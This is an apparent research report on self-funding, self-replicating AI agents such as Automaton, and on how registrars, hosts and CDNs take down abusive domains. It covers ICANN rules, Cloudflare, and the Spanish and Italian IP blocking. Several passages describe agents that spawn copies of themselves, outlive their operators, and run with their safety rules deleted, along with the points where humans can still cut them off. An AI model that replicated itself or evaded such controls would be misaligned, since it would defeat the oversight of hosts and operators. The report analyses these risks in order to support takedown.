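The payments use x402, a standard named after "402 Payment Required", a web message defined decades ago that few sites ever used. A seller's server replies to a request with a price. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the seller provides the service once the payment goes through. A bank or card company normally wants to know who holds the account, but a wallet requires only the right cryptographic key.

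Some domain sellers accept payment in the same way. Namefi claims in *Pay for Domains with a Crypto Wallet* that an agent can buy a domain with the stablecoin USDC without a Namefi account or API key. The registry or registrar can still suspend an ordinary domain bought this way, though an investigator may find it harder to identify the buyer.

A person has to start an Automaton agent. According to the project's description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program creates a wallet on first use and asks for a name, an opening instruction and the creator's address. It then runs in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking the result. When its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent with enough money can supposedly rent another server, fund a copy of itself, give the copy an opening instruction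 and leave it to run.

The program also contains three rules. The first forbids harming people or deploying malicious code, even if the agent would otherwise run out of money. Conway Research writes that agents can't alter these rules and that every copy inherits them. However, the licence lets anyone who downloads the code modify it, so a criminal could delete the rules, though they might still restrain an honest user's agent.

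Wen's claims about what the agents have achieved go well beyond what he has shown. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quotes his website as saying that the first automaton was already running, earning and improving. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that thousands of agents were checking for new versions of the code. He said he was loading $1,000 of server credits at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and that he had reached the limits on his personal credit cards.

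If that is accurate, agents were using Conway's computers heavily, but Wen was paying for at least some of that use. He gave no revenue figures and said that successful agents, like human traders, had reason to keep their methods secret. That may be true, but such secrecy makes the claim of profit impossible to check.

The agents also depended on a small number of companies. Wen wrote on the project's page that he had bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud, so whoever controlled those machines could switch the agents off. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that these supposedly sovereign agents used models run by large centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Removing the identity check makes it harder to find an agent's operator, but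 the host and the model provider can still cut the agent off.

Work on the public code seems to have slowed within a few months. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*, a profile from about three months after the launch, records that the last change to the code was a month old and rates the project's responsiveness as inactive. This inactivity doesn't prove that Conway Cloud had closed. The profile also records 4,524 stars, which are bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, so they measure interest rather than use.

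In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis, which claims to be an agent on Conway Cloud, reports more than 230 hours on the service, a remaining balance of about $7.61, and 371 child agents, all of which had stopped running. The post recommends several ways to earn money but doesn't give the income from any of them. A person could have written it, and none of its claims can be checked independently. If true, they show that an agent could buy computing from Conway and start other agents, but not that it could pay for this out of its earnings.

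### Can agents earn enough to pay for their servers?

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent can support itself only if its expected revenue over a day or a week at least covers the cost of model use, paid tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They found only limited evidence that agents could do this over extended periods in realistic conditions.

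Qu and colleagues give modest examples. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running it continuously for a week would cost about $168, most of the $200, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different systems. In a 2025 test built on real freelance projects, an agent completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard. Newer agents would probably do better, but they might still not make a profit if each job requires many expensive model calls.

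A later platform, iLands, also makes agents pay for their computing. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad* reports that, according to the company, iLands had more than 89,000 agents by early October 2026. In September, 173 agents were dormant because they had run out of money. The rest may not all have been supporting themselves, since a person could also fund an agent. One agent offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. On 29 September, the agent recorded that it had five days' resources left and had earned nothing.

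Some agents have made sales. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes buying an essay from an agent that had emailed a philosopher to ask for paid work. But Bronsdon contacted the agent because the idea intrigued him, and such curiosity may not last once these emails become common.

Counts of registered agents can also overstate how many are working. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined an identity register for agents on Ethereum from January to June 2026. About 95 percent of more than 34,000 registered agents had no recorded client, and users had registered most of the agents in batches. The percentage may not apply to Automaton agents, which use the same registration standard on a different blockchain, Base, where OB-David reports much more activity. Many agents may also do business that the register doesn't record.

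Renting and renewing servers may be easier than earning the money to pay for them, and it doesn't require an AI model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents a program for servers that distribute freely licensed videos and pay their own rent in Bitcoin. Every 12 hours, each server checks its funds against fixed rules. If it has less than 30 days' rent left, it extends its rental. If it can pay for a new server and still keep a reserve, normally 90 days' rent, it rents one, installs the program and transfers 40 percent of its remaining Bitcoin to it. A server with less than two days left sends its money to the richest server it can find.

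Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program in a simulation of the Bitcoin network and SporeStack, a real marketplace that sells servers for Bitcoin. In the first run, the program started with €10,000 and had no income. The first server's descendants grew into a fleet of 33, and the last of them expired on day 153. In a second run, with simulated income, the fleet was still running after 510 days. But they had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half of the payments. The test shows that the software can rent, fund and replace servers in a simulated market, but not that customers would pay for the service or that a real host would tolerate a fleet that attracted complaints.

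Humans still had some means of control over the servers. All the servers depended on the same marketplace. They also checked one online code repository every minute and installed any changes without verifying who had made them. Anyone with access to that repository could have changed or stopped the whole fleet with a single update.

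## How do registrars and registries suspend domains, and how fast?

A registrar can put a domain name on hold in seconds. Most of the delay in a takedown comes earlier, while someone notices the site, gathers evidence and waits for the registrar to decide. That delay matters more when software can register a replacement within minutes.

### From complaint to suspension

Suppose the real bank's security team finds the fake login page, looks up the registrar and writes to its abuse contact. Every registrar and registry of generic domains must offer an email address or web form for abuse reports, according to *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* from SIDN, the .nl registry.

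The team should send the registrar the exact link, because the bare domain may show only an empty page. *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a post by the registrar NiceNIC for its customers, also recommends including screenshots, timestamps, scan results and a note on whether the abuse is continuing. A message that only calls the site suspicious gives the registrar little evidence to act on.

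The registrar checks that it manages the name, that the complaint concerns abuse it has to act on, and that the evidence supports the complaint. Before setting clientHold, it also has to check that the domain hasn't been compromised, because it would normally leave a compromised domain for the owner to fix.

If the registrar refuses or never answers, the bank can turn to the registry, which has a similar duty under its own contract with ICANN. The bank can also complain to ICANN, which checks whether the registrar kept to its contract but doesn't suspend domains itself. ICANN's compliance staff don't review whether the reported phishing is real (ICANN, 2026). A registrar that falls short receives inquiries and notices, then a formal breach notice, and can eventually lose its right to sell generic domains. This process puts pressure on careless registrars, but it is too slow to help people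 who received the text message this morning.

### What the contracts require

ICANN's contracts have included duties on monitoring and reporting abuse since 2013, according to the DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025). Since amendments took effect on 5 April 2024, a registrar with actionable evidence that a customer's domain is being used for DNS abuse must also promptly take whatever steps are reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse.

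Evidence is actionable if the information readily available to the registrar is enough to reasonably decide that someone is using the name for abuse. This working test for what ICANN calls well-evidenced abuse appears in the *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) from the GNSO, the part of ICANN that develops policy for generic domains. The test sets no minimum number of screenshots or blocklist entries, and the registrar may find the evidence itself. The bank's link and screenshot would normally be enough, but an unexplained blocklist entry might not be.

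There is also no fixed deadline for suspension. "Promptly" means within a reasonable time under the circumstances, and GNSO working group members who wanted a precise limit for a related new duty didn't get one. The contract sets a 24-hour limit only for reviewing well-founded reports of illegal activity from police or other authorities in the registrar's own jurisdiction, and the suspension may come later.

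### Frauds outside the definition

In ICANN's contracts, DNS abuse means malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting people who enter a genuine address to a fake site), and spam that delivers any of these. The fake bank clearly qualifies as phishing.

Many other frauds aren't among the five technical abuses covered by the 2024 duty, such as a fake shop that takes payment and sends nothing, or an investment site that persuades people to transfer their savings voluntarily. If the shop also imitates a known brand or steals card details, a registrar could reasonably treat it as phishing. Registrars can suspend any fraudulent site under their own terms of service, but the 2024 duty doesn't require them to suspend these. NiceNIC advises people with complaints about a site's content to consider the host, the courts or the website's operator. Police reports are the main exception, because the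 rule on illegal activity isn't limited to the five technical abuses.

The definition also leaves out a lawful service that has no responsible owner. For example, an agent could outlive its operator and keep selling translations from its own website, though nobody has documented such a case. The registrar would have no abuse to stop. It could still act if the holder's contact details were false or the renewal fee went unpaid, but an agent with a mailbox and some money might meet both requirements.

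### ICANN's enforcement record

NiceNIC relays figures that ICANN published on 2 June 2026 for the first two years under the amendments. Between 5 April 2024 and 5 April 2026, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480. About 66 percent led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8 percent led to steps that disrupted it, often on compromised domains. The investigations contributed directly to action against more than 25,000 domains.

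ICANN had counted 192 investigations in the first six months, so it must have opened them more slowly after that. SIDN reported that registrars and registries had disabled just over 4,000 domains under the rules in about the first year, so most of the 25,000 would fall in the second. If the two counts are comparable, ICANN has moved towards fewer and larger cases.

The totals include only the cases that ICANN pursued. If the bank reports the fake site and the registrar suspends its domain the same afternoon, ICANN never hears of it. For comparison, NiceNIC (2026) claims to have suspended 8,160 domains in April 2026 alone. The 25,000 figure is therefore a rough measure of what ICANN's pressure added, but a poor measure of how many domains the industry suspends.

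Few complaints to ICANN become cases. From July 2025 to June 2026, ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints and rejected 97 percent of them as invalid. In its monthly data for June 2025 to May 2026, ICANN (2026) lists 9,928 rejected phishing complaints. In 4,451 of them, the domain was already on hold or disabled, and in another 4,106, the complainant hadn't shown that anyone had first reported the site to the registrar or registry. About half of all the rejections came in May 2026, so these shares may not be typical.

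When ICANN writes to a registrar, the first letter is usually enough. Over the same twelve months, it sent 203 first notices about phishing and 40 second ones. It resolved 202 phishing cases, of which 136 ended with the registrar suspending the domain. In 44 others, the registrar turned out to have no actionable evidence. ICANN issued breach notices over DNS abuse only in July 2025 and didn't suspend or terminate any registrar's accreditation on that ground. At its October 2026 meeting in Bali, its compliance staff reported a pending case against a registrar that had been too slow to stop abuse, according to *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* in Domain Brief, a German newsletter on the domain industry.

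### How long suspension takes

DNSRF measured how quickly registrars and registries suspended domains from September 2024 to March 2025. It collected phishing and malware links from blocklists such as OpenPhish, excluding free subdomains and link shorteners to focus on registrars and registries. It measured the time from when a link appeared on a blocklist to when the registrar or registry disabled the domain, for example by putting it on hold, removing its name servers or deleting it.

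| Reports followed by suspension or another disabling step | September 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | 11% | 22% |
| Within 7 days | 18% | 48% |

Registries took an average of 7.8 days to act and registrars took 8.2, presumably counting only the reports that led to action. Speed varied much more between individual registrars. Among those with at least 50 reported domains, most disabled fewer than 10 percent of those domains within a day, while some were consistently faster.

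These rates probably understate how many harmful pages went offline. DNSRF counted no action if a host deleted the page, or the owner of a hacked site cleaned it up, while the domain stayed active. The registrar may also not have known about a link when the link was added to a blocklist. A few errors inflate the rates, because domains that merely expired count as disabled.

ICANN's contracts set no 24-hour deadline for acting on DNS abuse, so DNSRF seems to misread them when it describes 24 hours as the standard and calls the average times non-compliant. The first day is still worth measuring because malicious domains last only four to six hours on average, according to research DNSRF cites. A registrar that acts after a week may be suspending a name that the operator has already abandoned.

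The improvement is encouraging, but the amendments may not have caused it. DNSRF considers it too early to tell, and its measurements began five months after the amendments took effect, so they provide no baseline. The NetBeacon Institute, which studies DNS abuse, might provide one, since it launched its measurement platform well before the amendments took effect. DNSRF also projects that the industry won't handle reported domains within 24 hours until at least 2033. A straight line through its two figures would reach that point around 2029, but six months of data is too little to support either forecast.

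Newer figures are available for only one company, NiceNIC, which reports an average response time of 2.0 days in April 2026, up from 1.7 in March, and says it suspended 79.1 percent of the domains that people complained about. These figures aren't directly comparable with DNSRF's averages, which look far worse, because NiceNIC presumably measures from when it receives a complaint, and a response isn't necessarily a suspension. Nobody outside the company has checked its numbers.

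### Checking the customer's other domains

Suppose the operator tells an agent to register 50 names that resemble the bank's. Someone reports one, and the registrar suspends it. Under the present contract, the registrar doesn't have to look at the other 49, even if all 50 are in the same account. The operator can move the login page from one name to the next, and the bank has to find and report each one.

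On 18 August 2026, a GNSO working group proposed changing this. Once a registrar has actionable evidence that a customer registered a name for abuse, it would have to do an associated domain check, which means finding connected names and investigating whether they are used for abuse too. The duty wouldn't apply to compromised domains. It could apply to a name that is no longer active, so an operator couldn't avoid the check by taking the first page down before the registrar looked.

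The registrar would use information it already has to decide which names are connected. The obvious link is a shared account or customer. Others include similar spelling, shared name servers and signs of a coordinated campaign, and no single sign would be decisive in every case. The registrar would investigate the connected names before deciding what to do about them. It would also have to record when it ran the check, what it reviewed and what it did next. ICANN would review the policy after two years.

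Some evidence suggests that such checks would find many related domains. ICANN researchers studied generic domains created in the first quarter of 2025, and a mailing-list thread continued by Walia (2026) quotes their results. At least 16 percent of the new domains appeared to belong to batches. For every three malicious names the researchers took from blocklists, they found about two other names in the same batches. They thought the true rate was probably higher because they had left out many valid batches, including those of more than 1,000 domains. A name in the same batch as a malicious one isn't necessarily harmful, so a registrar would still have to examine it.

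Software makes it easier to buy domains in batches and can make those batches harder to recognise. Webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026) warns that AI tools let people automate registrations across thousands of accounts, whereas ICANN designed its contracts for abuse on a human scale. If an agent opens a new account for each of the 50 names, the shared-account test won't detect the batch. The registrar then has to rely on patterns such as spelling, timing and name servers, which an agent could also vary.

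The proposal covers only names held at the same registrar and doesn't require registrars to coordinate, so an operator could limit its effect by spreading names over several registrars. It would work best against operators who carelessly buy from one company. Many may still do so, given how many batches ICANN's researchers could see from outside. A separate policy process is meant to address unrestricted API access, which lets software buy domains in bulk, but the GNSO Council had not yet convened it as of August 2026.

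### Are blocklists good enough evidence?

The case for these checks depends partly on blocklists. The thread that Walia continued also cites an Interisle study, which reported that 10 percent of the generic domains registered in 2025 had ended up on a blocklist and that nearly all of these were registered for malicious purposes. A message on an ICANN mailing list (2026) objects to calling a domain malicious because it appears on a blocklist. Its writer compares a blocklist entry to hearsay, which courts usually exclude, and wants facts about what someone did with the domain. The writer suggests that the lists could at most be used to pick out registrations that deserve a closer look.

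The proposal largely addresses this concern. Only actionable evidence would trigger a check, a condition the GNSO working group chose partly to exclude unsubstantiated reports and predictions of future abuse. Registrars would investigate connected names rather than suspend them automatically, so they could use a blocklist as a filter, as the writer suggests. But each registrar would decide how much evidence is enough, and a hurried one might treat the list as proof.

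The objection applies more strongly to the statistics, because Interisle's share, DNSRF's suspension rates and the batch study all start from blocklists. If the lists contain many mistakes, some of the names that registrars apparently failed to suspend were harmless. If the lists miss many harmful names, the problem is larger than these studies' figures.

Linking domains on weak evidence could also harm legitimate customers. Hundreds of unrelated customers may buy through the same reseller or use the same privacy service, which replaces their contact details with its own. Under the proposal, registrars should not assume that such customers are one person. Public commenters broadly supported the checks but asked for firmer evidence requirements to protect legitimate domains, according to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*.

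### Where the proposal stands

The checks were still a proposal after the Bali meeting of October 2026. Nearly all the recommendations had the working group's full consensus in August, but ICANN's advisory committee for ordinary internet users objected to the guidance on safeguards and to the plan for measuring the policy's effect. The public then had 40 days to comment. The working group was due to start reviewing the comments in Bali, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*.

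In its communiqué of 26 October, ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee asked for the rules to be in force before the next group of new domain endings goes live. It also suggested that registrars share information, which could help against operators who spread their purchases across registrars. But the communiqué contained no formal consensus advice to ICANN's board, according to Domain Brief.

The working group still has to finish its final report, and then the GNSO Council and the board have to approve it. An earlier timetable from the NCSG, ICANN's group for non-commercial users, scheduled the draft for February 2027 and the final report to reach the Council by June 2027. The draft came out about six months early, so the rest may move faster too. But registrars probably won't have to comply until well into 2027 at the earliest, because ICANN also has to work out implementation.

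### Country-code domains

Everything so far applies to generic endings. Registries for country-code endings, such as .nl and .fr, set their own rules, often under national law. If the fake bank used a country-code ending, ICANN would reject the complaint as out of scope, as it did with 471 phishing complaints between June 2025 and May 2026. The real bank would have to rely on the registrar, the national registry or the authorities.

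Many European country-code registries don't share ICANN's definition of abuse. Their association, CENTR, wants them to weigh each case individually, if necessary with the competent authority. They can also suspend domains without judging the website. According to CENTR's *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed*, a registry can ask the holder to correct doubtful registration data and suspend the associated domains if the holder doesn't.

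Suspending domains whose holders can't be verified could reach cases that ICANN's definition of abuse misses. A fake shop registered under an invented name could be suspended even if nobody can prove fraud, and so could an agent's website with no identifiable person behind it. The process takes time because the holder needs a fair chance to answer, and a fake bank can do most of its damage in that time. CENTR, which represents country-code registries, says that country-code domains have significantly lower levels of abuse. It has an interest in saying so, and it credits a combination of measures, including cooperation with authorities.

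### Wrongful suspension and appeal

The owner of a wrongly suspended domain can ask the registrar to reconsider, but ICANN's contracts don't require registrars or registries to offer an appeal against an abuse suspension. A discussion in Bali drew attention to this gap, according to Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*. The registrars and registries see no need for such a requirement.

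Their view is hard to test because ICANN's abuse figures concern companies accused of doing too little, not how often registrars suspend the wrong site. Registrars have more reason to worry about ICANN than about the customer. A registrar that ignores good evidence risks a breach notice, while one that wrongly suspends a cheap domain may lose only a small annual fee. Associated domain checks would make mistakes more harmful, because one mistaken link could take down all of a customer's domains. Software could also produce convincing false complaints in bulk, though nobody has yet shown that this is a common cause of wrongful suspension.

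According to the transcript of the working group's May 2026 discussion, GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1-May18* (2026), existing mechanisms may not give people harmed by the checks a sufficiently transparent remedy. Some participants replied that remedies for suspension belonged in a later policy process. That is consistent with the group's narrow remit, but registrars could then have to run the checks before their customers gain any right to challenge the results. The ICANN Business Constituency (2026), which speaks for business users, asked for binding time limits for registrars together with recourse for domain holders.

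CENTR proposes a minimum standard of clear terms, transparent procedures and a right to object to any decision made without a public authority. It expects a separate policy process on appeals, but the GNSO Council hadn't decided to start one by early November 2026.

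## What can hosts and content delivery networks remove?

If the registrar refuses to suspend the fake bank's domain, or takes a week to decide, the real bank can complain to the host. A host can delete the page, but a CDN that merely passes on traffic can only make it harder to reach.

### How a host handles a complaint

The bank's security team looks up the domain's IP address and then the network that announces it, which normally publishes a contact for abuse reports. If the site uses a CDN, the lookup leads to the CDN, so the team has to start there.

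The host's staff check that the address is theirs, find the customer who was using it and open the link. They may see nothing wrong, because some phishing pages appear only on phones or only to visitors from the bank's country, so it helps if the complaint includes a screenshot. They then delete the page if they can open the customer's files. If they can't, as on some rented virtual servers, they either forward the complaint to the customer with a deadline or disconnect the server. If the customer bought the server through a reseller, the complaint may have to go to the reseller first, and the page stays online in the meantime.

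A host can reasonably give the owner of a hacked bakery site a deadline to clean it up, but the operator of a fake bank site would use that time to collect more passwords and copy the files to another host.

### What the law requires

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host isn't liable for what a customer stores as long as the host doesn't know the material is illegal. Once it knows, it has to remove the material or disable access to it "expeditiously" to keep that protection. The DSA doesn't make hosts search for illegal material.

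Under the act's notice-and-action rules, every host must offer an electronic way to report illegal content. A proper notice includes the exact link, an explanation of why the content is illegal and, normally, the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. Legally, a notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. This should be easy for a copied login page. The host must then decide promptly and objectively, tell the sender what it decided and, in most cases, give the customer reasons for any removal.

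Like ICANN's contracts, the DSA sets no deadline in hours. But its definition of illegal content is far wider than ICANN's definition of DNS abuse, since it covers anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law. A notice about a fake shop that takes money and sends nothing would therefore count. If a service is lawful, the host would have no illegal content to remove, even if the operator has disappeared.

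American law leaves hosts more freedom. Under Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Courts have generally applied this even when the service knew about the material. The section also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. An American host is thus legally protected whether it deletes the fake bank or leaves it up, and its own terms of service usually determine which it does.

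Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges, so prosecutors can pursue a host that knowingly helps a fraud. It also doesn't block intellectual property claims or some claims about sex trafficking. It protects a service only for information that came from someone else, so an AI website builder that writes the copied login page itself might not qualify. The law is unsettled on how far this protection extends to material that a company's own model generates.

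Copyright has its own procedure under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A host keeps its protection from copyright liability if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. The customer can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the material unless the complainant sues. A bank can also use this procedure against phishing pages, because they usually copy its images and text. The phisher is unlikely to send a counter-notice, because it requires a name, an address and consent to the jurisdiction of an American court.

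Both the DSA and the DMCA distinguish hosts from caches and from "mere conduits", as Cloudflare points out. The DSA treats an ordinary CDN as a cache. The CDN has to delete its saved copy once it learns that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal, but a complaint about a page that is still online doesn't give it the same duty as a host. Cloudflare writes in *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* that few laws oblige CDNs and security services to deal with content. The company has an interest in that reading, but the two statutes largely support it.

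### What Cloudflare does as a host and as a CDN

Cloudflare's most recent figures, in its *Transparency Report H2 2025* (July to December), show how much the company's powers depend on its role.

| Role | Action | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Phishing reports that led to action by Cloudflare or the customer | 177,864 |
| Host | Phishing actions on Cloudflare's own initiative | 237,822 |
| CDN or security service | Actions against phishing and other technical abuse, mainly warning pages | 427,125 |
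| Registrar | The same, for domains bought through Cloudflare | 3,310 |
| CDN or security service | Domains restricted in one country on official orders | 2,791 |
| Any | Domains dropped over child sexual abuse material | 1,337 |
| Any | Domains dropped under US court orders | 5 |
| Any | Domains dropped voluntarily for other reasons | 0 |

Cloudflare has become much faster at removing phishing that it hosts. In the first half of 2024, it took a median of 3.4 days to act on a report. It then introduced new software, and the median fell to under an hour in the second half of the year. By late 2025, software resolved 89 percent of these reports, again with a median under an hour. For hosted abuse that the software didn't handle, the median was 154 hours (more than six days), including the time customers get to respond.

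A median response time under an hour could interrupt a campaign that would otherwise run for several hours, but it might be too slow for a page on one of Cloudflare's hour-long temporary accounts. The company reported these figures itself, and they don't include how long a page was online before anyone reported it. Customers filed only 840 counter-notices and appeals over phishing, about one for every 500 actions. That low rate suggests few mistakes, but phishers have little reason to appeal, and some wrongly accused customers may have moved elsewhere.

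Cloudflare also sometimes looks beyond the reported page. While handling copyright reports, it used software to find related accounts and cut off storage service to 59,843 of them, without waiting for a report on each one. ICANN's working group wants registrars to make a similar check on a customer's other domains.

When Cloudflare only passes on traffic, it sends the complaint to the customer's abuse contact. If the customer doesn't provide or monitor one, the complaint goes to the customer's host, according to Cloudflare's *Customer abuse report obligations*. That fallback would matter for an agent whose operator has stopped reading email. For phishing and malware, Cloudflare also shows visitors a warning page before they reach the site.

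The warning works only while the traffic runs through Cloudflare. Cloudflare resists court orders over copyright on the same grounds, arguing that a site becomes accessible again as soon as it leaves the network. Many domains that American courts ordered it to drop had already left when it checked.

The company calls blocking ineffective, yet it acted more than 400,000 times against technical abuse on sites it didn't host. Blocking can still help against phishing because a phishing link loses most of its value within hours, whereas a pirate site has regular visitors and good reason to move. By the time the fake bank's operator notices the warning and enters new name servers at the registrar, many of the people who received the text message will have tapped the link and seen the warning instead of the login page.

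### Malicious domains behind shared addresses

Cloudflare sits between visitors and servers, which also affects statistics about where abuse is hosted. Mashood and Nabeel found that, among their 1.52 million domains, eight of the ten IP addresses serving the most attacker-created domains belonged to Cloudflare.

The addresses in the ranking are described as hosting addresses, but a lookup for a domain behind a CDN returns the CDN's address, wherever the page is hosted. The ranking therefore shows where someone can send a complaint, which may not be where the content is. If 1,000 fake banks ran on servers at 50 hosts in 20 countries and all used Cloudflare as their CDN, the ranking would show 1,000 domains on a few Cloudflare addresses and none at the 50 hosts.

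Some of the domains were probably hosted on Cloudflare's own products, but the data can't separate these from the rest. The study also counted registered domains, not subdomains, so any number of fake bank sites under pages.dev would count as one domain at most. It therefore misses much of the abuse that Cloudflare could delete outright.

The next largest networks after Cloudflare were one with 523,395 attack domains and Amazon's cloud with 218,808. The three networks' counts add up to nearly the study's total number of attack domains, but they can't be read as shares of that total because a domain that changed networks could be counted more than once.

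Mashood and Nabeel want researchers and large networks to set up automated takedown channels. In their data, the median attack domain had 493 recorded lookups, while the busiest 1 percent had more than about 91,600 each. A team that can't review everything would do better to start with the busy domains than with the newest complaint, although lookups are only a rough guide to harm because security scanners and infected computers can repeat them many times.

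### Should infrastructure companies judge websites?

Cloudflare argues that infrastructure companies should generally serve everyone regardless of content, especially with services that protect sites from attack. It says complaints about content should go to the platform or host closest to it. Cloudflare applies different abuse policies to its hosting, security services and core internet technology such as DNS. It has voluntarily dropped sites whose users set out to harm others in only a few well-publicised cases, and in none during 2025.

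The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, rejects this as a "pass-through" defence. It argues that Cloudflare's services keep harmful sites accessible, fast and safe from attack, and contrasts the company with Amazon Web Services, which explicitly prohibits some content. Spamhaus concedes that forwarding complaints might seem logical from a technical perspective, but finds the policy troublesome.

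The case for acting at the CDN is strongest with phishing. A warning reaches every visitor, whichever country the server is in, and recognising a copied login page doesn't require ruling on political speech or a broadcasting contract. Cloudflare accepts this in practice. The case is weaker when legality depends on a licence or on one country's law, because a private company then has to decide a legal question for a large part of the web, possibly without hearing from the site's owner.

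Harm to bystanders arises mostly when someone other than the CDN blocks its addresses. Cloudflare can put a warning on one domain without affecting the others at the same address, but an internet provider that blocks the address cuts off all of them. Football leagues in Spain and Italy have used address blocking on a large scale, so measurements of the damage now exist.

### Football blocking in Spain

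On 18 December 2024, a commercial court in Barcelona authorised LALIGA, Spain's top football league, and a Telefónica television company to have internet providers block the addresses of pirate streams. A match lasts about two hours, so removing a stream the next morning is of little use to the league. LALIGA can update the list of addresses every week and even during matches, without a new order for each address. According to RTVE's *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (2026), the providers accepted the measures without opposition. Apparently, nobody represented the owners of other sites at those addresses.

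*Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* covers January to the start of June 2026. It is a study by OONI, a non-profit that measures internet censorship, and uses tests that volunteers ran on their own connections. In its main method, OONI classed an address as blocked if it worked reliably from Germany but more than 90 percent of attempts from a Spanish network failed within the same hour. OONI then checked which of 9.2 million domains used the blocked addresses.

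It found 7,441 blocked addresses and about 554,500 affected domains. The damage depended heavily on how each company assigns addresses:

| Network | Blocked addresses | Affected domains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's main network | 2,218 | 501,305 |
| Squarespace, a website builder | 1 | 18,592 |
| Amazon's main network | 4,286 | 11,647 |

Amazon tends to give customers their own IP addresses, while Cloudflare and Squarespace put thousands of sites behind a single address. During most broadcasts, blocking 4 to 20 addresses affected more than 400,000 domains, including sites belonging to Amnesty International branches, UNICEF and the Australian Senate.

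RTVE describes all the affected domains as legitimate, but OONI's total includes the pirate sites themselves. OONI also inferred most of the effect from domain records instead of trying to open every site, and it had to use later records for blocks before May. But it probably missed some blocks, because its volunteers left many addresses untested. The total covers five months of short interruptions, and many of the domains may have had hardly any visitors in Spain.

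Two cases illustrate the disruption these blocks cause. RTVE reports that Redsys, Spain's main card-payment platform, has repeatedly failed to confirm online purchases on match days. Xataka's *Un desarrollador español ha descubierto que su videojuego funciona perfectamente en España* describes a game developer whose server used a Cloudflare address range that providers blocked on 12 days between 15 August and 6 September 2026, once for eight hours. That range begins with 188.114, as do some of the busiest attack addresses in Mashood and Nabeel's ranking, so a blocklist based on their ranking could have cut off the game too.

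The developer solved the problem by renting a server in Germany for about €4 a month. If Cloudflare doesn't answer within five seconds, the game sends its traffic through the German server. A pirate could do the same until LALIGA found the new address, and a coding agent could probably set up the fallback in a few minutes.

### LALIGA's defence

In its *Official statement* (2025), LALIGA denies that the blocking is indiscriminate and blames Cloudflare for the damage, accusing it of deliberately using legitimate businesses as a "digital shield" for pirates. Cloudflare does choose which customers share an address, and it could presumably move heavily reported ones to addresses of their own. But its whole network works by sharing addresses, and the statement offers no evidence that Cloudflare does this to protect pirates.

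LALIGA's press release *The Committee on Economic Affairs, Trade and Digital Transformation* (October 2025) makes a better case for the blocks. It calls them proportionate and limited to matches, and OONI's measurements support the claim about timing. It also cites a Grant Thornton study in which only 11 percent of LALIGA's notices to technology companies led to the suspension of an illegal broadcast. If most requests fail while the match is on, the league has some reason to want a faster remedy.

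The press release also claims that piracy fell by 60 percent in the 2024/25 season. It credits the drop to global efforts with other competitions and to cooperation with companies such as Akamai and Vercel, which disable streams during the match so that nobody has to block addresses. Even if the figure is right, it mainly supports quick removal by hosts and CDNs. OONI reports that Vercel has called the address blocking indiscriminate.

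In March 2025, the court rejected challenges from Cloudflare and the cybersecurity group RootedCON because nobody had presented evidence of damage, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga’s Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*. OONI has since provided evidence of lost access, but not of lost income. TechRadar's *Cloudflare and La Liga's conflict deepens as piracy legal battle continues* reports that Cloudflare has appealed to Spain's Constitutional Court.

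A parliamentary committee rejected a proposal on the blocking in October 2025, then approved a non-binding one in April 2026 that asks for proportionate measures and supervision of the league's lists. Blocking resumed with the new season in August 2026 and reached 550 addresses at once on the first matchday. The ruling expires after the 2026/27 season, according to Xataka's *Ha vuelto LaLiga*, so LALIGA will need a new authorisation to continue.

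### Italy's Piracy Shield

Italy has a faster system with less review. Since February 2024, rights holders have entered IP addresses and domain names into Piracy Shield, a platform run by the communications regulator AGCOM. Internet providers must block each entry within 30 minutes, and neither AGCOM nor the providers review it first. The rights holder is responsible for mistakes.

AGCOM doesn't publish the list. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed it in *90th Minute* from a leaked copy, which they checked against lookup pages run by AGCOM and an Italian internet provider. By June 2025, the list had included 10,918 addresses, and 98.6 percent of them were still blocked.

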